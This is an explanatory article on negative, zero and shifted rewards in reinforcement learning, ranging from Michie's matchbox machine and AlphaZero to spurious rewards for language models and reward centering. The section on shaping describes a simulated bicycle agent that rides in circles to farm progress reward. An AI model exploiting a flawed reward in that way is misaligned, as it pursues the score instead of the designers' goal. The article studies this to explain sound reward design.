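# Negative and Zero Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

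## Rewards are signed numbers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, takes an action and receives a single number, the *reward*. Nobody shows it the right answer. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward. Programs that play chess and Go at superhuman strength learned this way, and engineers also use it to train robots and language models.

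In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that may be positive, zero or negative. Newcomers often assume that it has to be positive, mostly because a reward in everyday speech is something pleasant, so "a reward of −10" sounds like a contradiction. The technical term also covers what ordinary language would call punishment and indifference. Both positive and negative feedback were part of the idea from the start. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" of 1911 held that animals come to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction and to drop those followed by discomfort. Alan Turing's 1948 design for a learning machine had a "pleasure-pain system" in which pleasure made the machine's tentative choices permanent and pain cancelled them.

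### A maze of three squares

A robot starts on square 1 of a very small maze, which has three squares in a row, numbered 1 to 3, with a pit to the left of square 1 and the exit to the right of square 3. The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose, here the square the robot stands on. The robot's *actions* are a step left and a step right. The designer sets a reward of +10 for reaching the exit, −10 for falling into the pit, and 0 for any other step. The pit and the exit are *terminal states*, where the run stops and no further reward follows. One run from the start to a terminal state is an *episode*.

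A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually given as a probability for each action in each state. Always stepping right is a policy, and so is tossing a coin on every square to choose a move.

Training aims at a large *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight to the exit receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. If it steps right, then back, then right three times, it gets the same +10 two steps later and its return drops to about 6.6. If its first step is to the left, it receives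 −10.

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and it depends on the policy. Under "always step right", the three squares have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Under coin-tossing, the values are −5, 0 and +5, even though the rewards are the same. Square 2 has a value of zero because a robot there is equally likely to end in the pit or at the exit, and the two outcomes cancel out. Actions also have values. A step left from square 1 has a value of −10 under either policy.

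The formula doesn't require $R$ to be positive. The agent has to determine which return is larger, and 8.1 is larger than −10 just as it is larger than 3.

### Penalty, punishment, negative reinforcement

A negative reward, or *penalty*, is a number below zero. In psychology, *punishment* is a consequence that makes the preceding act less common. A penalty often has this effect, but not always. Suppose the robot faces two doors, each of which ends the episode, one with a reward of −1 and the other with −10. Both rewards are penalties, but a robot that learns well will end up going through the first door nearly every time, so the act followed by −1 becomes more common.

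*Negative reinforcement* is nearly the opposite of punishment, despite its name. "Reinforcement" means that a behaviour grows stronger, and "negative" means that this happens because something unpleasant goes away. For example, a driver fastens the seat belt to stop the chime, and fastens it sooner next time. A designer could write this as a reward of −1 for every second of chiming and 0 once it stops. The agent would learn to fasten the belt without ever receiving a positive reward.

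Writers on machine learning have used "negative reinforcement" for what psychologists call punishment. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, used "negative reinforcements" for feedback that makes losing moves less likely, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses "negative reinforcement" in the same sense in *Machine Learning Explained*.

### The matchbox machine

Donald Michie had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. By 1960 he was a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh. He was interested in machine intelligence but, according to Brooks, had little hope of getting time on a computer, so he built a learning machine from matchboxes. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and each reward was a handful of glass beads.

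MENACE always moved first. Each box stood for one position it could face, with rotations and reflections of the board counting as the same position. Michie counted 287 positions, while Brooks and all the later builders he could find got 304. Each box held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To make a move, the operator took the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front determined which square MENACE played. The box then stayed open until the game ended.

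The opening box held twelve beads, four for each of the three distinct opening moves (corner, edge and centre). Boxes for the machine's second move held three beads of each colour, boxes for its third move held two, and boxes for its fourth held one. The fifth move needed no box because only one square remained.

After a win, the operator put the chosen bead back into each open box with three more of its colour. A draw earned one extra bead per box. After a loss the operator kept the chosen beads. The rewards were therefore +3, +1 and −1, and since the share of beads in a box *is* the policy, their effect is easy to calculate. In a box with three colours every move starts with a chance of 33%. After one game the chance of repeating the chosen move is:

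| Machine's move | Beads per colour at the start | After a loss | After a draw | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 27% | 38% | 47% |
| Second | 3 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Third | 2 | 20% | 43% | 56% |
| Fourth | 1 | 0% | 50% | 67% |

A single bead counts for more late in the game. Michie wanted this because he reasoned that more recent choices probably contribute more to the outcome. One defeat can permanently rule out a fourth move, while the probability of the opening move that led there falls by only a few points.

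Michie played 220 games against the machine over two days. *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (Gardner, 1962), a column in *Scientific American*, reports that MENACE was drawing steadily after the twentieth game. Michie then tried to trap it with unsound moves, which worked until the machine learned to meet them, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. Brooks could not reproduce results this good in simulation and suspects that Michie chose his games to teach the machine. In Brooks's own results, performance depended heavily on which rewards the machine received in training. A perfect opponent never loses, so a machine trained against one received only +1 for draws and −1 for losses, and never the +3 that reinforces winning moves. Usually within about 200 games, it drew every time. But against an opponent who played a quarter of his moves at random,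 it won only 38% of its games, while a machine trained against such an opponent won 56%.

### When a box ran empty

Penalties remove beads from a box, and a box cannot hold a negative number of beads. Oliver Child, a school student in Brussels who built a copy of MENACE and then wrote a computer version, describes in Chalkdust's *Menace* how some boxes lost all their beads when he trained it against a perfect strategy. By convention, the machine "resigns" when it reaches an empty box, because every move it could make there has led to defeat too often. This does little harm in a rare position, but when the opening box emptied, the machine could no longer start a game.

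The accident is unsurprising. In Brooks's simulation, an untrained MENACE lost 76% of its games to a perfect player and drew the rest, so the opening box loses about half a bead per game on average. Twelve beads would last about 23 games if play did not improve. Child put more beads in the box. This fixed the problem but slowed learning, because each bead was now a smaller share of the total. Brooks did not let his program remove the last bead from a box. Michie's 1963 paper has no rule for this case.

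Gardner had a smaller machine of his own that played hexapawn, a game with three chess pawns a side on a three-by-three board, in which draws are impossible. Each of its 24 boxes held one bead per legal move. When the machine won, the player put all the beads back, leaving the boxes unchanged. When it lost, the player removed only the bead for its last move. An empty box meant that every move from that position lost, so the machine resigned and the player removed the bead for its previous move, penalising the choice that had led to that position.

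Expressed as rewards, a win was 0 and a loss was −1. In Gardner's sample run, the machine played perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it lost, so rewards don't have to be positive. Gardner did see a use for positive rewards. His scheme was meant to reach perfect play quickly, but someone who wanted the most wins in a short tournament of, say, 25 games might do better to add beads for wins as well. Bad moves would then disappear more slowly, but the machine would be less likely to choose them.

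### Win, draw, loss

Many board-game programs still receive no reward except a score at the end of the game. The best-known is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to be both general and strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) scores each finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In terms of rewards, every move before the last earns 0, even one that captures a queen, and without discounting the return from any position is the final result.

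AlphaZero's neural network estimates this result for each position as a value $v$, from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win. If a position leads to a win in 50% of games, a draw in 30% and a loss in 20%, the correct value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. After each game, training reduces the squared gap between $v$ and the actual outcome. A draw therefore lowers the estimate where $v$ was positive and raises it where $v$ was negative.

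The zero for draws was new. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go, where Silver and colleagues could treat every game as won or lost, and it estimated the probability of winning. Draws are common in chess. AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 match games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and lost none. The score given to a draw can therefore change which of two positions ranks higher. Under AlphaZero's scoring, the position above is worth 0.3 and ranks higher than one that leads to a win 55% of the time and otherwise to a loss, which is worth 0.1. If a draw scored −1, the same as a loss, the first position would be worth 0 and the second still 0.1, reversing their order. Scoring a win, draw and loss as 2, 1 and 0 removes the negative number but keeps the original order, with values of 1.3 and 1.1.

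Michie had used +1, 0 and −1 as well, in a program that simulated the matchboxes on a Pegasus 2 computer, but he noticed that giving each number a fixed meaning was a poor idea. He thought it obvious that a draw deserves a reward after mostly defeats and a punishment after mostly victories. The revised program therefore kept a running average $\mu$ of past results, giving recent ones more weight. After a game with result $V$, it multiplied the odds of each chosen move by $M^{V-\mu}$, where $M$ is a number above 1 that is larger for moves near the end of the game. For example, if $M = 2$, a chosen move had a 40% chance, and the game ends in a draw ($V = 0$), the chance stays at 40% when past results average 0, rises to 49% when they average −0.5, and falls to 32% when they average +0.5.

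The sign of a reward matters in some learning systems, while in others only the differences between rewards matter. Adding one to all of AlphaZero's scores would not change which position is better. The same change to Gardner's hexapawn machine would give it +1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so no bead would ever leave a box and no losing move would ever disappear.

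## What a single number can teach

*Instructive feedback* gives the right answer, as when a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and the teacher writes 56 beside it. *Evaluative feedback* scores the pupil's answer, for example 0 out of 10, without giving the right one. A reward is evaluative. After a defeat, MENACE lost some beads but received no information about which moves would have won.

A learner with only evaluative feedback has to try several answers and compare their scores. If it is told that its answer to a four-option question is wrong, it still has three options to choose from, whereas being told that the answer is C would leave it nothing to work out. The learner also needs a baseline to compare each score with. Michie's revised program used a running average of past results, and many learning methods use the result the agent expected.

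### The prediction error

The agent keeps an estimate $V(S)$ of the value of each state $S$. After a step, it has received a reward $R$ and reached a new state $S'$, which has an estimate of its own. The *prediction error* $\delta$ (delta) is what the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(S') - V(S)$$

The agent then moves its old estimate by a fraction of the error:

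$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The fraction $\alpha$ (alpha) is the *learning rate*, here 0.1. This method is *temporal-difference learning*, because it compares estimates from two successive moments.

If the step ends the episode, $V(S')$ is 0. An agent that expected 5 and gets 0 then has a prediction error of −5, and it lowers its estimate by a tenth of that, to 4.5. An agent that expected −6 and gets −2 has an error of +4 and raises its estimate to −5.6. So a zero can discourage and a penalty can encourage. A positive reward can also disappoint:

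| Expected | Reward | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | −2 | +4 | −5.6 |
| −6 | −10 | −4 | −6.4 |

Estimates for actions work the same way. If two actions have estimates of 5 and 4.7, one unexpected zero lowers the first to 4.5, and an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate switches to the second. If an action keeps earning zero, its estimate falls from 5 to 4.5, then 4.05, then about 3.65. The errors shrink as the estimate falls, and once the agent expects 0, another zero doesn't change the estimate.

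A step that earns 0 can have a positive error if it leads somewhere better than expected. In the three-square maze, suppose every estimate starts at 0, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the robot always steps right. On the first run, only the last step produces an error, and the +10 at the exit raises the estimate for square 3 to 1. On the second run, the step from square 2 to square 3 still earns 0, but square 3 now has an estimate of 1. The error is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the estimate for square 2 rises to 0.09. On the third run, the estimate for square 1 begins to rise too. Over many runs, the estimates approach the true values of 8.1, 9 and 10, although the first two steps always earn 0.

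Dopamine neurons show a similar pattern. In experiments published in the 1990s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues gave monkeys juice after a signal and recorded the firing of single neurons. Unexpected juice produced a burst of firing. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the burst came at the signal, and the juice itself made little difference. When the juice did not arrive, firing dipped below its resting rate at about the time the monkeys expected it. The reward at that moment was zero, but the prediction error was negative. A neuron's firing rate, like the number of beads in a matchbox, cannot fall below zero.

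### Is one number enough?

In his *reward hypothesis* of 2004, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes the larger claim that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as a means of maximising reward.

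One objection is that most goals have several parts. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, disputes the assumption that the reward can be a single number, or *scalar*. Silver and his co-authors had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they regarded methods that keep them separate as solutions for special cases.

A weighted sum cannot always express what a designer wants. Suppose a designer marks a delivery robot's three possible routes out of ten for speed and for care. The first route gets 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. A designer who insists on some of each wants the third route, but no choice of weights selects it. If the weights add up to 1, the third route always scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more. A single number can still select the third route if the designer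 uses the lower of the two marks, because the first two routes then score 0. This is not a weighted sum, so the case for a single number depends on how freely the designer may combine the marks.

Rewards are usually restricted to *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the present state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) showed that such rewards cannot express some tasks. In one example, a robot on a grid with an obstacle in the middle must go all the way round the obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. A suitable reward would have to rank both of these policies above every other fixed rule for choosing a step on each square.

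No Markov reward can make circling in each direction earn more than shuttling between any two neighboring squares. Suppose that circling clockwise earns at least as much as circling counterclockwise. Then there is at least one square where a counterclockwise robot would lose nothing by always turning back. A robot that turns back there shuttles between two squares and earns at least as much as one that circles counterclockwise. The same argument works with the directions swapped.

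The state is missing the robot's previous direction. If the designer includes it, a reward of 1 for continuing in the same direction and 0 for turning back is enough. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that decides, for any finite environment, whether a Markov reward can express a given task, and constructs the reward if one exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

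- Any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Preferences do not run in circles.
- Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighted coin makes a toss between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as the banana.

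Not everyone accepts these conditions. Some philosophers doubt that justice and mercy can be compared. Bowling and colleagues connect the condition about coin tosses to learning methods that avoid risk or pursue several objectives. The four conditions guarantee a reward of some kind, but that reward may depend on the entire history, which an agent with limited memory can't store.

The fifth condition rules this out. Adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the difference between them by a discount factor, but it may not reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward represents it, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. The circling task fails the fifth condition because a clockwise step from a given square is the better choice if the agent arrived there clockwise and the worse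 one if it arrived counterclockwise.

The theorem also gives the sign of a reward a precise meaning. Bowling and colleagues assign a value of 0 to the empty history, in which nothing happens, so a step has a negative reward exactly when that step alone is worse than nothing happening. The five conditions don't require any reward to be positive.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Even where a reward could express the task, the agent may not have learned the task from it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier runs and cannot try anything for itself. Li and colleagues kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with useless or misleading ones: zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1.

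One of their tasks was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. A run ends when the hopper falls, or after 1,000 steps. The table gives the average length of a run for ATAC, one of the algorithms they tested, on a record of random behaviour and on a record of middling quality:

| Policy | Steps, random record | Steps, middling record |
|---|---|---|
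| The recorded runs themselves | 22 | 457 |
| Direct imitation of the record | 93 | 541 |
| ATAC, true reward | 79 | 808 |
| ATAC, true reward, falls deleted | 567 | 840 |
| ATAC, all zeros | 714 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 553 | 999 |
| ATAC, negated reward | 959 | 998 |

The negated reward penalizes the hopper for staying up and moving forward, yet the hopper trained on it hardly ever fell. Part of its advantage over the true reward comes from how Li and colleagues prepared the data. They deleted the recorded moments of falling from the records with wrong rewards, and the same deletion takes the true-reward agent from 79 steps to 567 on the random record. The fair comparison is with the true-reward agent trained after this deletion, and the agents with zero and random rewards did about as well as it did, given how much the results varied between training runs. Run length measures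 only whether the hopper stays up, but on records like these the two most cautious algorithms generally scored well on the full task too. The true reward still had some influence, because Li and colleagues used it to choose how cautious each algorithm should be.

That caution was one of the hidden sources the agent learned from. An offline agent cannot check what happens after an action that nobody recorded, so many offline algorithms assume that the outcome would be bad. In a simple version that Li and colleagues ran on a small grid, the algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the reward, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in the record. The penalty for an action recorded once is ten times the penalty for one recorded a hundred times. So even with all-zero rewards, the agent was learning from penalties, which came from the algorithm instead of the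 data. It could keep them low by staying in situations that the record covers well, a tendency that Li and colleagues call a *survival instinct*.

The agents also learned from the recorded data. A hopper's recording stops when it falls, so the longer runs are the better ones, and an agent that tries to stay within the data learns to keep its balance. By contrast, all recorded runs of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, last 1,000 steps, however well it runs. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better on the half-cheetah than the recorded behaviour or direct imitation. On data from random half-cheetah behaviour, an algorithm called CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward, 1.0 with zero rewards and −5.4 with the negated reward. An expert scores about 100.

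More varied data can even hurt agents trained on wrong rewards. When the recorded runs came from many different policies, there were more ways to stay within the data, including poor ones, and agents generally needed the true reward to tell them apart. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as a control, to measure how much a good result depends on the reward. They also warn that if the data carries a social bias, changing the rewards may not remove it.

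Their tests with a robot arm included a true reward that ranged from −1 to 0, so negating it gave the arm a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Failed attempts lasted 500 steps, so they tended to earn more than quick successes. Even with the negated reward, the two most cautious algorithms generally matched or beat direct imitation. The data treated the goal as a place where the agent could stay forever, while failed attempts ended when time ran out. An agent cautious enough to avoid the points where the data ends will therefore head for the goal.

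### Random rewards for language models

A language model has usually learned a great deal before it receives any reward. During *pretraining*, it predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the real next piece serves as the correction, which is a form of instructive feedback. Reinforcement learning comes later, so an improvement at that stage may draw on abilities the model already has.

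Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how misleading such an improvement can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This method samples several answers to the same problem, makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and makes the others less likely. Normally a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Shao and colleagues tried other rules and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which it solved 49.4% before this training:

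| Answers that earned 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answers containing a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

The model learned nothing when every answer received a reward of 0. GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same problem, so identical rewards provide no training signal. Li's offline agents could learn from rewards of 0 only because their algorithms added a preference for familiar situations.

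Coin-toss rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have another source. Shao and colleagues found a clue in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers contained Python code, though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than answers in plain language. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share containing code to about 90% or more. They could get much of the benefit without any reward by making each answer begin with a sentence about using Python, which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In most of their tests on Llama models and on OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrong or random rewards brought little improvement or made the models worse.

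Rewards assigned by coin toss are as likely to discourage an answer as to encourage it, so it is less obvious why they would favour code. In the revised 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a limit on how far GRPO can change a probability in one update. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Common habits therefore have more room to grow. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, and results went up or down by chance across runs with different random seeds.

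Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculated a limit on the clipping effect and concluded that it is not a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model more confident but does not by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama models and on QwQ, another Alibaba model. They argue that stronger models benefit more because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards do less damage.

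Memorised test problems are another possible source. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that wrong rewards push Qwen models towards retrieving stored answers. Results from Shao and colleagues partly fit this. On the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

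Some of the gain may also be measurement error. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared accuracy figures in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results, and *Spurious Rewards* is the first paper on their list of discrepancies. If the starting score is too low, a model that learns to answer in the expected way looks as if it has learned mathematics. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the untrained model's score considerably. Chen and colleagues also cite a rebuttal by Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

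Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the rewards more cleanly. They compared two saved versions of OLMo2, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from a more carefully selected mixture. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems that neither could have memorised. When the answers came from the earlier version, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. With answers from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7.

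The best single run showed a much larger gain, taking the later version from 13.5% to 80%. But Mao and colleagues had to measure accuracy to pick the best of the 16 runs, so the selection used information that random rewards don't provide. The averages are better evidence, and they still show that the same rewards had different effects on models that had been trained differently.

The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of each training problem with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards could strengthen only what the model was already producing, and without the instruction it had no cue to produce anything like mathematics.

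## When adding a constant changes nothing

A constant added to AlphaZero's scores counts only once per game. Many other agents receive a reward at every step, so for them the constant accumulates. In a task that never ends, it accumulates by the same amount whatever the agent does.

The proof needs only the formula for the return. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward, which is called a *reward shift*, gives

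$$G'_t = (R_{t+1}+c) + \gamma(R_{t+2}+c) + \gamma^2(R_{t+3}+c) + \dots = G_t + c\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$$

The last sum, $x$, equals its first term plus $\gamma$ times the whole sum, so $x = 1 + \gamma x$, which gives $x = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for any $\gamma$ below 1. Adding $c$ to every reward therefore changes every return by $c/(1-\gamma)$. Since a value is an expected return, the value of every state and action changes by the same amount under every policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = -1$, all values fall by 10. An action worth 3 more than another is still worth 3 more, and the best policy doesn't change.

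Multiplying every reward by a number $k$ multiplies every return by $k$. If $k$ is positive, the returns stay in the same order, though the gaps between them can grow or shrink. If $k$ is negative, the order reverses and the agent learns to pursue what it should have avoided. If $k$ is zero, all policies are equally good. All of this also holds for tasks that end.

Suppose the controller of a wind turbine earns 0.8 per step for keeping the blades turned into the wind and 0.5 for leaving them where they are. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of doing one or the other for ever are:

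| Change to the rewards | Rewards | Value of turning | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 0.5 | 8 | 5 | Turning |
| Add −1 | −0.2 and −0.5 | −2 | −5 | Turning |
| Multiply by 10 | 8 and 5 | 80 | 50 | Turning |
| Multiply by −1 | −0.8 and −0.5 | −8 | −5 | Leaving |

Subtracting 1 from each reward turns two positive rewards into two penalties but doesn't change the task. Once the value estimates have adjusted, the prediction errors are also the same. A controller that always turns the blades and has learned a value of 8 has an error of 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = 0. After the shift, the learned value is −2 and the error is −0.2 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.

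Temperature scales can be shifted and rescaled in the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but it doesn't change which of two days is hotter. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) calls this the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), however, limits its statement about multiplication to *unregularised* learning, where the agent maximises the reward alone. If an algorithm also gives a bonus for varied choices, multiplying the rewards by 10 makes that bonus a tenth as large relative to the rewards.

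Bowling and colleagues interpret the sign of a reward by comparing a step with nothing happening. An agent in an endless task can only choose between endless futures, and nothing happening isn't one of them, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

### Subtracting the average reward

If adding a constant doesn't change the task, the designer can choose the constant that makes learning easiest. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average reward per step, so that the remaining rewards average zero.

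"Reward Centering" illustrates the benefit of subtracting the average reward with a loop of three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B earns 3 and the other two steps earn 0, so the average reward is 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of A, B and C are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between A and B is about 2 in both cases, but all three values include the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which grows from 10 to 100. An error of 1% in an estimate near 100 is half the size of the gap. After centering, the values for $\gamma = 0.99$ are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

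An agent chooses between actions by comparing their values, so the shared part is useless to it. It still has to learn that part, and if the estimates start at zero, each one has to climb to the shared level separately. Reward centering replaces all this climbing with a single number, an estimate $\bar R$ of the average reward, which the agent subtracts inside the prediction error:

$$\delta = R - \bar R + \gamma V(S') - V(S)$$

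The simplest $\bar R$ is a running average of the rewards received so far, like the average of past results in Michie's revised program. This works well when the agent is evaluating the policy it follows, but often it follows a different one, for instance because it takes random actions to explore. Naik and colleagues tested this case on a row of seven states with a reward of 7 for stepping off the right end and 1 for stepping off the left, after which the agent returned to the middle. A policy that steps left or right with equal probability earns 0.25 per step on average. When the agent tried to evaluate that policy while going right 70% of the time, its running average settled at about 0.5. An error of 0.25 in the average shifts every value by 0.25/(1 − γ), which is 25 when $\gamma = 0.99$. They instead adjusted $\bar R$ by a small fraction of the prediction error, which accounts for the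 difference between the two policies, and the resulting estimate was much closer to 0.25.

They then added centering to *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that moves the estimate for each action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In one task, the agent controls a queue for a group of servers. Accepting a job earns 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on its priority, and rejecting it earns 0. Ordinary Q-learning did worse as $\gamma$ approached 1, but the centered version did not. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent's highest action values in states it visited late in training were around 268 without centering and 0.42 with it.

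Naik and colleagues also ran the queue with −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 added to every reward. With −8 added, accepting the most important job earns 0 and every other reward is negative. All five versions have the same best policy, but ordinary Q-learning learned very differently on each, because its estimates started at zero while the values it had to learn depended on the constant added. With centering, the five learning curves were about the same.

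Other tasks gave similar results. In PuckWorld, an agent pushes a puck towards a moving target, and its reward is never above zero because it is proportional to minus the puck's distance from the target. Ordinary Q-learning improved there as $\gamma$ rose and then got worse, whereas the centered version kept its performance. In Catch, where the agent earns 1 for each falling fruit it catches and −1 for each one it drops, ordinary Q-learning performed well even with a high $\gamma$. It no longer did so when Naik and colleagues subtracted 2 from every reward, which made no difference to the centered version. Centering may therefore not help much when a task's rewards already suit the algorithm. It mainly removes the dependence on where the designer placed the zero.

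*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested reward centering with several other algorithms. On simulated robots, centering raised the reward earned per step by an average of 10.76%. Naik and colleagues also suggest that centering would let an agent change its discount factor during training, since the centered values hardly change when $\gamma$ does. They warn against applying the method directly to tasks with episodes, because subtracting a constant can change the best policy when the agent influences how long an episode lasts.

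### The bicycle that went in circles

Designers often want to add a reward that is more informative than a constant. If the only reward is at a distant goal, an agent acting at random may take a very long time to find it. To guide the agent there, the designer can add a *shaping reward*, which is an extra reward given, for example, for making progress.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward encouraged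 this behaviour.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple version of the problem. An agent moves along a row of four squares with a goal beyond the last one. Each step between squares gives a reward of −1, the final step into the goal gives a reward of 100, and rewards are not discounted. Going straight from the first square to the goal gives a total reward of 97.

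If we now add a bonus of 3 for each step forward between squares, the direct route gives 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. A step back gives −1 and the step forward again gives 2, so each detour adds 1 to the total. Ten detours before entering the goal bring the total to 116, and a thousand bring it to 1,106. Another detour always increases the total, so the agent has no reason ever to finish.

A smaller bonus would help in this case. With a bonus of 1, a step forward earns 0 and a step back still earns −1, so a detour lowers the total reward. But the designer would have to find a safe size again for every task, which is hard with a bicycle because it can return to its starting point by many routes.

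### Charging for retreat

Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that is safe without such calculations. The designer assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's row of squares, $\gamma$ is 1 and the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward adds 3, as before, but a step back now subtracts 3:

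| Reward rule | Step forward | Step back | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for progress | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

A round trip again gives a total reward of −2, as in the original task. In the same way, a cyclist's climbs and descents cancel out over any route that ends where it started.

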